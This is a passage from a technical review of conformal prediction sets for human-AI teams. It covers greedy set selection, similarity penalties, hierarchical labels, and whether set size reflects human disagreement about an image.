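With three labels, one can check all seven non-empty sets. Sixteen labels give 65,535 sets, which a computer can still check, but 50 labels give more than a thousand trillion. De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of labels.

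Their proof turns a known hard problem into a problem about prediction sets. In a network of people, a clique is a group in which every two members are friends, and deciding whether a large network contains a clique of k people is NP-hard. In the proof, each of the n people becomes a label, and all labels are equally probable. An imaginary expert never confuses two friends. For each true label, the expert is equally likely to choose that label or any label that is not its friend. If a prediction set consists of k mutual friends, the expert is right whenever the set contains the true label, which happens with probability k/n.

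Conversely, suppose a set reaches an accuracy of k/n but contains people who are not friends with each other. Removing the person with the most non-friends in the set won't lower accuracy, and repeating this leaves a clique of at least k people. Any fast method for finding the best prediction set would therefore also find cliques quickly.

Even a rough approximation is hard to guarantee. A set containing only the most probable label always reaches at least 1/L of the best possible accuracy, where L is the number of labels, and the theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee substantially more in every case. But this limit concerns the worst case, and the proof relies on confusion matrices designed to be difficult. De Toni and colleagues suspect that the problem is easier for some kinds of matrix, because a simple algorithm almost always found the best set in their experiments.

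Their greedy algorithm ranks the labels by the classifier's probability and then works in rounds. Round k uses only the top k labels. It starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the label that raises the estimated accuracy most, or lowers it least, until it has added all k. The algorithm returns the set with the highest estimated accuracy from all the rounds. The number of steps grows with the fourth power of the number of labels, so 50 labels take about six million steps.

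The husky photograph from the previous section gives an example of such a set. The classifier gives husky 0.55, malamute 0.35 and wolf 0.10. Suppose the person cannot tell huskies from malamutes and, shown either, gives each answer half the time, but always recognises a wolf and never mistakes a dog for one.

1. The only set in round 1 is {husky}, with an accuracy of 0.55.
2. Round 2 adds the malamute. The person now guesses between the two breeds, and accuracy falls to 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.45.
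3. In round 3 the algorithm starts with husky again and can add either remaining label. The malamute would lower accuracy to 0.45, but the wolf raises it to 0.65, so the wolf joins first. Adding the malamute afterwards brings accuracy down to 0.55.

The algorithm returns {husky, wolf}, which includes wolf, at a probability of 10%, and omits malamute, at 35%. Its coverage is 65%, against 90% for {husky, malamute}. Accuracy improves because the person no longer guesses between the two breeds. The classifier has in effect chosen husky over malamute for them, and it will be wrong whenever the dog is a malamute.

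De Toni and colleagues prove that, for every input, the greedy set has at least as high an estimated accuracy as any conformal set based on the same ranking. This is because round k ends with all of the top k labels in the set, so the algorithm checks every set that such a conformal method could return. The guarantee covers only estimated accuracy, which comes from the classifier's probabilities and the model of human choice. If either is wrong, a real person could do better with the conformal set.

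The greedy algorithm can also miss the best set without violating its guarantee. The estimated accuracy of a single label is its probability, so the algorithm always starts with the most probable label, and it never removes a label. Its set therefore always includes the classifier's first choice, though it can leave out the second, as it did with the malamute. In the three-label example, the algorithm goes from {1} to {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3} and misses the best set by returning all three labels, with an accuracy of 0.49.

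### How much the simulated experts gained

De Toni and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial tasks with ten labels. They trained one model as the classifier and another to simulate a human expert, and controlled how good the expert was by adding noise to one of the inputs it learned from. They compared greedy sets with conformal sets built from four scores: LAC, APS, RAPS and SAPS. Each conformal method used the error level that gave the highest accuracy on the test data, an advantage it wouldn't have in practice.

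Greedy sets gave the highest accuracy in every task, and brute force search did no better. The gain was small when both the classifier and the expert were good. With a 90% accurate classifier and the lowest noise level, accuracy rose from 94.4% with the best conformal method to 95.3% with greedy sets. The gain was larger with more labels and weaker experts. In a task with 50 labels, where the classifier alone was about 70% accurate, an expert who was 38% accurate alone reached 72.7% with the best conformal sets and 81.8% with greedy ones.

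A second test used ImageNet16H, a dataset of 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, each distorted at four levels of noise. It has about six human answers for each distorted photograph. De Toni and colleagues estimated a confusion matrix from these answers and let the choice model simulate an expert who uses the sets. At each noise level they set aside 800 photographs for calibration and tested on 400, and they repeated this ten times with different splits. Average accuracy was as follows:

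| Noise level | Expert alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal sets | Greedy sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| 95 | 0.859 | 0.895 | 0.946 | 0.951 |
| 110 | 0.771 | 0.857 | 0.919 | 0.925 |
| 125 | 0.603 | 0.792 | 0.860 | 0.874 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a shortlist of any kind. At the highest noise level, conformal sets raise the expert's accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, and greedy sets add another 1.4. At the lowest noise level, greedy sets add no further improvement. The differences between greedy and conformal sets are about as large as the variation between the ten runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 0.9 points for greedy sets.

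It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from skipping confusable labels. The greedy algorithm uses the human confusion matrix for each input, but the conformal scores do not. De Toni and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference. A simpler method could use the same matrix to pick the best list length for each photograph without skipping any labels. It would satisfy the same guarantee, but the experiments did not include it.

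The contents of the sets give more direct evidence that composition matters. For several true labels in one of the artificial tasks, De Toni and colleagues measured how often the set contained both the true label and the label that the expert most often mistook for it. Greedy sets contained both a third to half as often as conformal sets did, although the greedy sets were larger overall. The worse the expert was, the less often greedy sets contained both.

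### A set that hides the hard choice

When a person tends to confuse two labels, the greedy algorithm is less likely to show both of them. This improves accuracy under the model, but it makes set size a poor warning that a case is difficult. A larger greedy set may mean only that the person can easily tell its labels apart.

The meaning of a missing label changes too. A conformal set built with LAC leaves out a label because the classifier gives it a low probability, whereas a greedy set may leave one out because the person would confuse it with another label. Someone who sees {husky, wolf} and doesn't know this could reasonably conclude that the classifier gave malamute a low probability. To know where the classifier was unsure, an overseer would need the probabilities as well as the set.

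Under strict use, the person cannot choose a label that the set omits. With {2, 3} in the three-label example, they are certain to be wrong in the 40% of cases where label 1 is true, though they would have got a third of those right without help. Average accuracy is still higher than without help, but the set causes the harm described in the first section. If label 1 were the diagnosis with the worst consequences when missed, few doctors would want a system that left it out.

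The greedy algorithm doesn't control coverage either. In the artificial task with the weakest classifier and the best expert, greedy sets contained the true label 50% of the time and LAC sets 64%, although accuracy was slightly higher with the greedy sets. On ImageNet16H the two methods had similar coverage, 93.1% for greedy sets and 92.3% for LAC at the highest noise level. The loss of coverage can thus be small in practice, but a hospital that needed 95% coverage could not specify it. Tuning a conformal method for human accuracy has a similar drawback, because the usual coverage guarantee requires choosing the error level independently of the calibration data.

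### From simulated experts to people

The main weakness of the evidence is that the simulated experts choose exactly as the greedy algorithm assumes. In both tests, De Toni and colleagues used the same choice model and confusion matrix to build the sets and to generate the answers. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm solves the mathematical problem well, but not that people would choose this way. De Toni and colleagues point out that the model may not match how people actually choose.

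They did compare the model with real answers that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had collected on ImageNet16H. The model overestimated people's accuracy, but its estimates rose and fell with the error level in much the same way as the real accuracy. This partly supports using the model to choose an error level. But all the sets in that comparison came from a threshold on the classifier's ranking, so we can't learn from it how people choose from a set such as {husky, wolf}.

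The ratio between two labels may not stay fixed when the rest of the set changes. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026), a study of an AI model, notes that adding a near-duplicate of an option, a similar option or a clearly inferior one can change the ratios between people's choices. In the standard example, someone who drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time will probably still drive half the time after a blue bus joins the route. If the ratio between driving and taking the red bus stayed fixed, and the two buses were equally popular, driving would fall to a third.

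*Categorize and randomize* (2024), a paper on the theory of choice, argues that such effects appear when people actually compare the options. In its example, a buyer becomes more likely to choose a car when the seller adds another that is worse in both quality and price. People have to compare confusable labels closely, so the assumption may be weakest where the greedy algorithm depends on it most. However, the effects may not carry over from choosing a car, which is a matter of preference, to identifying a dog, which has a right answer.

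Straitouri and colleagues tested how their system performs when this assumption is violated. In the most extreme version, whenever the person would have chosen a label that the set excludes, they choose a wrong label from the set instead, so a set of two or more labels gives them no advantage over working alone. The person who picked husky from {husky, tabby cat} 98% of the time would now pick it only 60% of the time. Simulated experts on CIFAR-10H still benefited from the system, but only because accurate classifiers often return a set containing just the true label.

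The greedy algorithm would do much worse under the same test. For the person who cannot tell huskies from malamutes, accuracy with {husky, wolf} would fall from 0.65 to 0.375, while accuracy with {husky, malamute} would stay at 0.45. The extreme version isn't realistic, since a person who wanted to answer malamute would hardly choose wolf over husky. But it shows that the advantage of leaving out a label depends on what the person would answer instead.

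The confusion matrix is limited because it averages over all photographs with the same true label, and a husky in deep snow may look more like a wolf than most huskies do. The matrices for CIFAR-10H and ImageNet16H also pool many people's answers, so they may not describe the individual who receives the set. A breeder and a veterinary student, for example, may need different sets for the same dog. Hullman and colleagues warn that settings tuned to maximise expert performance may be brittle when the task or the group of experts changes slightly.

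Later work has not always kept the model. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, keep it and use a greedy algorithm to select which of several experts to rely on for each image. They use conformal sets and again simulate how the experts choose from them. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had already learned the best error level from people's actual answers instead, which led to higher accuracy than the model-based choice. But their method saves time by assuming that the sets are nested, so it cannot search among sets that skip labels.

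*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) also uses no model of the person. Its 1,600 participants played a wildfire-fighting game in which the system limited which burning areas a player could treat. Each set contained the AI agent's highest-rated actions, and the number of actions was partly random. Players with this support scored about 30% higher than players without it and over 2% higher than the AI agent alone. The experiment supports limiting people's options, but like the earlier one, it did not test sets that leave out a highly rated option because a person might misuse it.

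Another approach lets the person propose a set before the AI changes it. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) asks the AI to avoid removing the true label if the person included it and to add it if they missed it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) has the same two aims, seeks the smallest set that meets them, and assumes nothing about how the person arrived at the proposal. Unlike the greedy algorithm, this approach gives the person's own candidates some protection. But it doesn't directly maximise the accuracy of the person's final choice, and a small set that meets both requirements could still be {husky, malamute}.

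*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration* also points out that when people and an AI exchange sets repeatedly, the AI's sets influence what people do next, so calibration on past data no longer works. A confusion matrix could go out of date similarly. People who regularly use a system that leaves out malamutes would get little practice recognising them, and a matrix made before they started using the system would no longer describe their mistakes.

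## Should a set keep similar labels together or apart?

The greedy algorithm tends to separate labels that a person would confuse. Other researchers want the opposite, a set of similar labels. Fargion, Dabah and Tirer (2026) give two examples in *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity*. If every disease in a set calls for similar treatment, a doctor can see what to do next before settling the diagnosis. And for most people, mistaking one species of sparrow for another matters less than mistaking a sparrow for a hawk.

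An invented example shows how much the two aims can conflict. A classifier gives a photograph correct probabilities of 0.5 for husky, 0.4 for malamute and 0.1 for tabby cat. The expert must choose a label from the set and never confuses a dog with a cat. But they cannot tell a husky from a malamute, so they guess between the two with equal probability when the set contains both.

| Prediction set | Coverage | Exact label right | Dog or cat right |
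|---|---|---|---|
| {husky, malamute} | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| {husky, tabby cat} | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| {husky, malamute, tabby cat} | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The set {husky, tabby cat} is the best of the three for naming the animal. But the expert who receives it sees an easy choice between a dog and a cat, and has no reason to hesitate before answering husky. When they answer husky, they are wrong 44% of the time (0.4/0.9).

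The expert does worst with {husky, malamute}, but this set shows which two breeds the classifier could not distinguish. An expert who knows they have trouble telling these breeds apart can take the photograph to a breeder. If the breeder can always tell them apart, the breeder will choose the right label from the same set in 90% of cases.

### A penalty for leaving the group

Fargion and colleagues start from a division of the labels into groups. CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, comes with 20 groups of five. They take any conformal score s(x, y) and add a penalty λ for labels outside the group of the classifier's first choice, ŷ(x):

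s_λ(x, y) = s(x, y) + λ · d(y, ŷ(x))

Here d is 0 if the two labels share a group and 1 if they don't. Calibration works as usual with the new score, so the average coverage guarantee still holds.

Under LAC, the three labels in the example score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. If the threshold is 0.92, the set contains all three. A penalty of 0.1 raises the cat's score to 1.0. The threshold rises too, because the penalty raises the scores of calibration examples whose true label lies outside the favoured group. If the threshold rises to 0.95, the cat drops out and {husky, malamute} remains.

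The threshold can never rise by more than λ, so the penalty cannot bring an outside label into a set. It can bring in labels from the favoured group, whose own scores stay the same while the threshold goes up. A set might therefore lose one cat and gain three dogs. Even so, average set size fell in the experiments, and Fargion and colleagues prove that a small penalty has this effect when

a · p₁ · n₀ < b · p₀ · n₁

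In this condition, p₀ is the probability that the true label is in the same group as the classifier's first choice, and p₁ is the probability that it is not. The average numbers of labels inside and outside that group are n₀ and n₁. The values of a and b depend on how the scores are distributed near the threshold. If a classifier picks the right CIFAR-100 group 90% of the time, p₁n₀ is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 and p₀n₁ is 0.9 × 95 = 85.5. Fargion and colleagues therefore expect the penalty to shorten sets unless a is far larger than b, which could happen with a very weak classifier or one dominant group.

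This makes the gain look more certain than it is, because a and b can differ greatly. Rearranged, the condition for a gain is that, among labels scoring near the threshold, those inside the group are true more often than those outside. Under LAC with correct probabilities, the two rates are equal, since every label at the threshold has the same probability. The penalty then gains nothing, which agrees with Sadinle and colleagues' proof that LAC already gives the smallest average size. So when the penalty improves on LAC, it is correcting a classifier that gives distant labels too much probability, and some of the doubt it removes was unjustified.

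### Similarity from the classifier's own features

The condition doesn't require the groups to make sense to people, so Fargion and colleagues also derive similarity from the classifier itself. Just before its output layer, a neural network represents each image as a list of numbers, called features. They average these features over the training images of each class, subtract the overall average and compute the cosine similarity between every two classes, which is 1 when the two resulting lists point in the same direction. The penalty for a label is λ × (1 − s), where s is its similarity to the first choice. A malamute would probably get a small penalty next to a husky, and a cat a larger one. The proof doesn't cover this version, which requires access to the training data and the inside of the model.

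For both versions, they set aside half the calibration examples to find the λ that gives the shortest sets. These are two of their results on CIFAR-100 at an error level of 0.05, with two sizes of the same image classifier:

| Classifier and score | Measure | No penalty | Group penalty | Feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, LAC | Labels per set | 3.68 | 3.17 | 2.92 |
| ResNet-50, LAC | Groups per set | 2.27 | 1.85 | 1.83 |
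| ResNet-34, RAPS | Labels per set | 5.79 | 4.52 | 3.79 |
| ResNet-34, RAPS | Groups per set | 3.40 | 2.29 | 2.22 |

With ResNet-50 and LAC, the group penalty shortened the sets in 91 of 100 random splits of the data, and the feature penalty did so in 98. At an error level of 0.1, the sets had less room to shrink, and their average size fell only from 1.62 labels to 1.54 with the group penalty and 1.53 with the feature penalty. Applying conformal prediction to whole groups instead reduced the average number of groups per set further, to 1.36 at the 0.05 level, but the average set then contained 6.80 labels because each group added all five of its labels.

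Fargion and colleagues also tried wrong similarities. Random groups doubled the LAC sets to 7.45 labels, and an equal penalty on every label except the first choice left them at 3.74. The gain for LAC evidently comes from similarity. The case is weaker for RAPS, where the equal penalty alone cut the ResNet-34 sets from 5.79 labels to 5.23. On Living-17, a dataset of 17 groups of four animals, the equal penalty gave slightly smaller RAPS sets than the official groups, 1.87 labels against 1.97.

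The penalty also changes which cases the sets cover. The higher threshold can only help include the true label when the classifier's first choice is in the right group, but the penalty can only push the true label out when the first choice is in the wrong group. Suppose the first choice is in the right group in 900 of 1,000 cases, and ordinary sets contain the true label in 860 of those and in 40 of the other 100. With the penalty, the numbers might be 875 and 25. Coverage is 90% both times, but a hawk is now more likely to get a set of three sparrows.

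Coverage of rare or difficult classes can also fall under the feature penalty. With RAPS on ImageNet and a target of 90%, coverage of the worst-covered class fell from about 60% to 49% when the penalty was added, but with LAC it rose from about 46% to 50%. Fargion and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes no significant difference to this measure overall.

### Letting the user define similarity

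Babbar's (2022) student thesis, *Set Valued Predictions for Human-AI Teams*, proposes that users specify how similar the labels are. For example, a doctor might want a set that contains cancer to list other lung diseases too. The user fills in a matrix with a distance for every pair of labels, and the ideal set minimises the largest distance between any two of its labels plus a penalty for size, subject to a limit on expected loss. Babbar uses the largest distance because adding similar labels to a set can lower the average distance even when one label is very different from the rest.

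That problem is hard to solve exactly, so Babbar uses a heuristic that puts the most probable label in the set, then shifts some of the remaining probability towards labels close to it and away from distant ones. It repeats this after each addition until no remaining label is above the threshold. Calibration uses the altered probabilities, which preserves the guarantee. A parameter sets how much probability moves, and a negative value pushes similar labels apart instead.

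Babbar tested this on CIFAR-100 with distances between the labels' names, taken from the language model BERT. The labels within each set became more alike in meaning, but the sets also tended to grow. Average size was lowest when the heuristic was nearly off, and it rose whether the parameter drew similar labels together or pushed them apart. Babbar's explanation is that moving probability around slightly worsens the classifier's ranking, so the sets need more labels to meet the same limit. At the strictest limit, the sets were so large that the heuristic could not keep dissimilar labels out.

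The thesis didn't test whether people decide better with such sets. In a preliminary survey about what a prediction set should look like, a few participants asked for more similar labels, but most gave no useful answer, so the survey is weak evidence that users want coherent sets.

The way similarity is defined also matters. CIFAR-100 groups dolphins with beavers, as aquatic mammals, and sharks with fish. But a person looking at a blurred fin is far more likely to confuse a dolphin with a shark than with a beaver. A penalty based on the official groups would tend to remove shark from a set whose top label is dolphin, leaving a set that is coherent in meaning but omits the label a person is likely to confuse with dolphin. Classifier features may be closer to visual similarity, but they reflect which classes the model represents similarly, and these may not be the ones people confuse.

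### Answering with the name of a group

A set can also name a group of labels instead of listing its members. In *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024), the labels form a hierarchy, and a coarse label stands for every specific label below it. For a photograph of a balance beam, the method returns the single answer "gymnastic apparatus", which is easier to understand for someone who doesn't know the names of the equipment.

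The user sets the maximum number of names an answer may contain. The method considers the answers within this limit whose specific labels have a combined probability of at least a required value, and picks the one that covers the fewest specific labels. To calibrate the required value, Zhang and colleagues start with a cautious one, lower it until the sets miss too many calibration examples, and keep the last value that passed.

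In one of their examples, a language model is asked when a building was completed. The true answer is 1979, and an ordinary conformal set contained six scattered years. Limited to one interval at an error level of 0.1, the method returned 1979–2019, which looks like the shortest answer but is the vaguest, because it covers 41 years. With up to four intervals, it returned 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019, a total of eight years.

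In *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025) also get smaller sets when they allow a set to combine more than one node of the hierarchy. A classifier limited to one name might have to cover a husky, a malamute and a tabby cat with "carnivore", which also includes bears. With two names, it could answer "sled dog" and "tabby cat".

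The trade-off between using fewer names and covering fewer labels needs an explicit weighting. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) gives each name a penalty of 1, plus β for each specific label it covers. On ImageNet, β was 0.04, so 25 extra covered labels added the same penalty as one extra name. At a coverage target of 98%, ordinary sets averaged 11.0 labels, while the hierarchical sets averaged 3.7 names covering 86 specific labels. Replacing each ordinary set with the smallest group that contained it gave a single name covering an average of 345 labels.

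Den Hengst and colleagues then compared hierarchical and ordinary sets on 500 random examples and preferred the hierarchical ones in 71% of cases on ImageNet and 57% on a text dataset. They judged the sets themselves, however, and could not hide which method had produced each one, a bias they acknowledge. Their study also measured which sets they preferred, and people may prefer a set that doesn't help them choose.

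An overseer who counts the names in a hierarchical set will misread it, because one name can cover many specific labels. The set {dog} has one name but covers more than 100 breeds in ImageNet, and a rule that flags only longer sets would miss it. An alarm for hierarchical sets therefore has to count the specific labels.

### Which labels appear together

Designers can check which labels their prediction sets tend to combine. Garcia-Ceja, Garcia-Banuelos and Jourdan (2023), in *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings*, trained classifiers to recognise six activities from the motion sensor of a phone in the user's pocket. For each activity, they took the prediction sets that contained it and calculated each other activity's share of the other labels in those sets. They call the resulting table a co-occurrence matrix. In the sets that contained walking downstairs, walking upstairs made up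 62.9% of the other labels and walking on the level 33.5%. Sitting appeared mostly with standing, which also involves little movement.

The co-occurrence matrix looked much like the classifier's confusion matrix with the correct answers removed, so activities that shared a set were also the ones the classifier mixed up. An overseer would hope for this, but the sets came from plain LAC. In greedy sets, husky might appear more often with tabby cat than with malamute. Comparing the two matrices could therefore serve as an audit, because if a pair is prominent in the confusion matrix but rare in the co-occurrence matrix, the overseer seldom sees those two labels together even though the classifier often confuses them.

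The co-occurrence matrix does not show how often labels share a set. Each column adds up to 100%, even for labels that seldom appeared with any other, such as sitting and standing. The matrix also records only pairs, so {downstairs, upstairs} and {downstairs, upstairs, walking} both count towards the same cell. Garcia-Ceja and colleagues therefore add a graph of how often each pair occurred and a chart of every complete set with its frequency. Six labels allow only 64 sets, but with more labels the chart has to leave out the rare ones.

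### When each aim is right

When the exact label matters and the person must choose from the set, keeping confusable labels apart gives the highest accuracy if the classifier distinguishes them better than the person does. In the husky example, this raises accuracy from 0.55, with all three labels in the set, to 0.60.

If only the group matters, the person's skill makes no difference when the set is coherent. Anyone who picks from {husky, malamute} will answer with a dog, which is right 90% of the time, while someone who picks at random from {husky, tabby cat} gets the group right only half the time. The expert in the example does better without the coherent set, because they recognise every cat but can't choose one from a set of dogs. Coherent sets are therefore most useful where people judge the group less well than the classifier does.

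The groups must also match the decision. A mole and a melanoma can look alike but need different treatment. If labels are grouped by treatment and the classifier's first choice is mole, the penalty discourages adding melanoma to the set, and the doctor may never see the label that would have changed the plan. Grouping by appearance would keep both labels in the set, but the doctor could no longer choose a treatment from the set alone. Which problem is worse depends on the consequences of the actions that follow.

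Lenient use, in which the expert may answer outside the set, narrows the gap between the two designs. Suppose the expert does so whenever the photograph suggests another label. They will then recognise the cat when {husky, malamute} leaves it out, but will go back to guessing between the breeds when given {husky, tabby cat}. Both sets yield 0.55, the same as no help. A coherent set is therefore the safer choice when the expert may answer outside it.

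The set {husky, malamute} is useful as a warning only if someone can act on it. If the expert can consult a breeder or get a clearer photograph from the owner, the warning can lead to a better answer than the expert would reach alone with either set. If nobody can tell the breeds apart from any photograph, the expert still has to guess, and will make fewer mistakes with {husky, tabby cat}.

A designer can use separate sets for the two jobs. The same probabilities can produce a plain conformal set, used to decide whether the case goes to a breeder, and a shortlist for the expert if it doesn't. An expert who saw both sets would know that malamute was still a candidate and might start guessing again, which would defeat the purpose of the shortlist.

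## Does set size track how ambiguous an input really is?

Using the size of plain conformal sets to choose which photographs go to the breeder works only if ambiguous photographs tend to get larger sets than clear ones. Information theory gives some reason to expect this. But when Hagos and Lundström compared set sizes with the labels people had given the same pictures, they found mostly weak correlations, and almost no correlation on one dataset.

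### A ceiling on average ambiguity

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) links set size to conditional entropy, H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about the label Y that remains for someone who has seen the input X and knows the true probabilities. It is 0 bits if every photograph has one certain label, and 1 bit if every photograph has two equally likely labels.

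Their simplest bound comes from imagining that we learn the label in two steps. We first find out whether the prediction set contains it, which resolves an uncertainty of h(α), the entropy of an event with probability α. We then find out which label it is. If the set contains the true label, at most log|C(X)| of uncertainty remains. If it doesn't, at most log(K − |C(X)|) remains, where K is the number of possible labels. Averaging over both cases gives

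H(Y|X) ≤ h(α) + α · E[log(K − |C(X)|), given a miss] + (1 − αₙ) · E[log|C(X)|, given a hit]

Here αₙ is α − 1/(n + 1), which is almost equal to α when there are many calibration examples. The bound holds for error levels below 0.5. With ten labels and an error level of 0.05, the bound is about 0.44 bits if every set has one label and 1.39 bits if every set has two.

Small sets therefore rule out high average ambiguity, but large sets don't prove it, because a poor classifier may return two labels for photographs that anyone could label. The true entropy could then be zero. So *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026), a paper on conformal prediction for language models, uses the bound to compare scores. At a similar miss rate, the score with smaller sets gives the tighter bound.

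The bound also concerns the average over all inputs. Suppose one photograph in ten is equally likely to have either of two labels and the rest are clear. A classifier that always returned a set containing only the most likely label would miss the correct label for half of the ambiguous photographs, or 5% of the total, and still reach 95% coverage. Ambiguous and clear photographs would get sets of the same size.

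Hagos and Lundström cite this result but print the entropy as H(X|Y), which is the uncertainty about the photograph given the label. The original bound is on H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label given the photograph, which is the relevant quantity here.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on how much the average prediction set shrinks when a classifier receives more information, such as the detail missing from a low-resolution photograph. The bounds use a loss of 1 for each label in the set plus 1/λ for missing the true label, the same trade-off that led Lorieul and colleagues to a single threshold λ. The value of the detail at a given λ is how much it lowers the smallest achievable loss. Under LAC, the reduction in average set size lies between the detail's values at two thresholds, the ones that calibration produces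 with and without the detail. Both bounds are approximate because the classifier's probabilities may be wrong and the calibration data are finite.

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is the average of these values over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Set size depends on only a narrow range of thresholds, so it can miss differences in ambiguity. LAC with a threshold of 0.15 gives two labels to a photograph with class probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and to one with 0.8 and 0.2, although their entropies are 1 bit and 0.72 bits. It gives only one label to a photograph with 0.86 and 0.14, although the entropy is still 0.58 bits.

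The average reduction in set size is therefore a reasonable measure of information if the classifier's probabilities are good. But an overseer needs to know about the particular photograph under review, and only a picture-by-picture comparison can show whether its set size is informative.

### Set sizes and human labels

To make that comparison, Hagos and Lundström trained eight image classifiers on each of four datasets and built prediction sets with LAC, APS and RAPS. For each combination, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation between set size and the number of distinct labels that annotators gave each image. This correlation is 1 if the two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. They also correlated set size with softmax entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities over the labels.

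| Dataset | Pictures | Annotators per picture | Share with two or more human labels | Set size and human labels | Set size and softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Objects, 10 categories | About 50 | 56.2% | 0.02 to 0.26 | 0.09 to 0.61 |
| MLRSNet | Scenes from above, 46 categories | 50 | 97.2% | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
| FER+ | Faces, 7 expressions | About 9 | 69.8% | 0.17 to 0.41 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
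| ImageNet-ReaL | Objects, 1,000 categories | 5 | 15.8% | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.81 to 0.95 |

The high correlations with softmax entropy are unsurprising, because both set size and entropy are computed from the same probabilities. A large set means that the classifier spread its probability over several labels, but people may still agree about the picture. People can also disagree about a picture that gets a small set. For one photograph in CIFAR-10H, some annotators answered airplane and others bird, cat or dog, while all three methods returned {bird}.

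Ordinary training encourages such confidence because each picture usually has a single label, often chosen by majority vote. If 30 of 50 annotators see a cat and 20 see a dog, the training label is cat. A classifier that learns to give cat a probability of 99% for such pictures will usually match the recorded label, so checking its probabilities against those labels won't expose the problem. Hagos and Lundström's classifiers were mostly well calibrated, with a median gap between confidence and accuracy of only 2.4 percentage points.

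Larger sets were not consistently more likely to contain the true label either, especially on MLRSNet and ImageNet-ReaL. With APS on ImageNet-ReaL, each of the eight classifiers had at least one group of set sizes in which no set contained the true label. Such a group may hold very few pictures, so this result doesn't mean that large sets are generally wrong.

Hagos and Lundström also measured how often a set exactly matched the annotators' labels, but these figures are hard to reconcile with their other results. On CIFAR-10H, 43.8% of photographs had only one human label, and LAC returned mostly single-label sets that were right about 95% of the time. We would therefore expect roughly 40% of the sets to match exactly, but the reported share is about 10%.

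### What a count of labels measures

The number of distinct labels is a crude measure of disagreement. A photograph gets two labels whether 50 people split 49 to 1 between cat and dog or 25 to 25. The entropy of their answers is 0.14 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second. If each of 50 annotators independently mislabels 1% of clear photographs, about 40% of those photographs will get at least one wrong label. Such mistakes could therefore account for much of the overlap on CIFAR-10H, and three of the four answers to the bird photograph may have come from one person each.

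In MLRSNet, the labels often mark several things in one scene. One sample image is labeled airplane, airport, buildings, cars, pavement and trees, all of which can be correct at once. Trees beside the runway should not enlarge the prediction set of a classifier trained to choose one category for the scene. For this image, all three methods returned {airplane, railway station}. Hagos and Lundström treat MLRSNet as challenging because 97.2% of its images have overlapping labels, but their classifiers were 84% to 95% accurate on it. The near-zero correlations on this dataset are therefore weak evidence about whether set size tracks ambiguity.

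ImageNet-ReaL has a similar problem. Its annotators saw eight candidate labels and decided whether each one was present in the image. Two accepted labels may be rival names for one object, or they may mark two objects, such as a laptop and a coffee mug. A classifier trained on single labels could divide its probability between the laptop and the mug. This would enlarge the prediction set even if both objects were easy to identify. Some of the correlation of 0.32 to 0.36 may therefore come from images that contain several objects.

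Set sizes also varied too little in some tests to allow a strong correlation. LAC sets on CIFAR-10H averaged between 1.01 and 1.06 labels, so most were singletons. Suppose 5% of the sets are pairs and the rest singletons, and we record only whether a photograph had more than one human label, as 56.2% did. Even if every pair belonged to one of those photographs, the correlation would be only 0.20. This shows how much identical sizes can lower a correlation, though the exact limit for the study may differ because it used the number of human labels. The sizes of these LAC sets also had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.39 with softmax entropy, although both come from the same probabilities.

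For each dataset, Hagos and Lundström chose the error level that gave the smallest average set size relative to coverage, which made small sets more likely. They also left empty sets out of the correlations, which removed some of the inputs LAC was least certain about. When they started with sets of at most two labels and gradually added larger ones, the correlation with human labels improved slightly.

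FER+ is the fairest of the four tests, because two labels for a picture are usually competing interpretations of the same facial expression, and set sizes vary enough to correlate strongly with softmax entropy, a measure of the classifier's own uncertainty. Even so, the correlation between set size and human disagreement was only 0.36 to 0.41 for LAC and 0.17 to 0.33 for APS and RAPS, although the APS and RAPS sets followed softmax entropy more closely. The true correlations may be somewhat higher, because counts from about nine annotators are noisy and noise lowers a correlation.

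Presenting the study at a conference in March 2026, Hagos and Lundström warned against treating set size uncritically as a proxy for aleatoric uncertainty. The results on FER+ and CIFAR-10H justify that warning, but they don't show that set size contains no information about ambiguity. The MLRSNet result shouldn't count as evidence for that stronger claim either.

### Calibrating on annotators' answers

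Calibrating only on majority-vote labels also means that conformal prediction guarantees coverage of those labels, but not of the other answers that experts considered plausible. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured the effect on photographs of skin conditions, with 1,949 test cases and 419 possible conditions. Dermatologists had given each case ranked lists of candidate diagnoses.

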